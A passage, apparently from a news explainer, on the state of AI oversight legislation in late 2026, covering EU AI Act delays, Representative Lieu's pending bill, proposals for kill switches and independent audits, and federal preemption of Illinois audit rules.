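| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Logs and a means of halting | Law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois audits | Independent audits every year | Due to start in 2028 |

Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill before the new Congress began on 3 January. By 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it doesn't pass by 3 January, someone will have to introduce it again. It may have a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. President Trump could still veto it, and he has resisted measures that might slow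 the industry.

Lawmakers had not agreed on an approach. AP reported on 4 December that the leading proposals included safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, and that some lawmakers also wanted kill switches. In September, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included internal and external auditors. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an expert panel to consider kill switches, two years after he vetoed a bill requiring them, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

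Congress could also weaken the Illinois audits. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Illinois could argue that its requirement isn't new, but the dispute might end up in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a different version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Lieu, who is also drafting a bill on testing and audits, wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.
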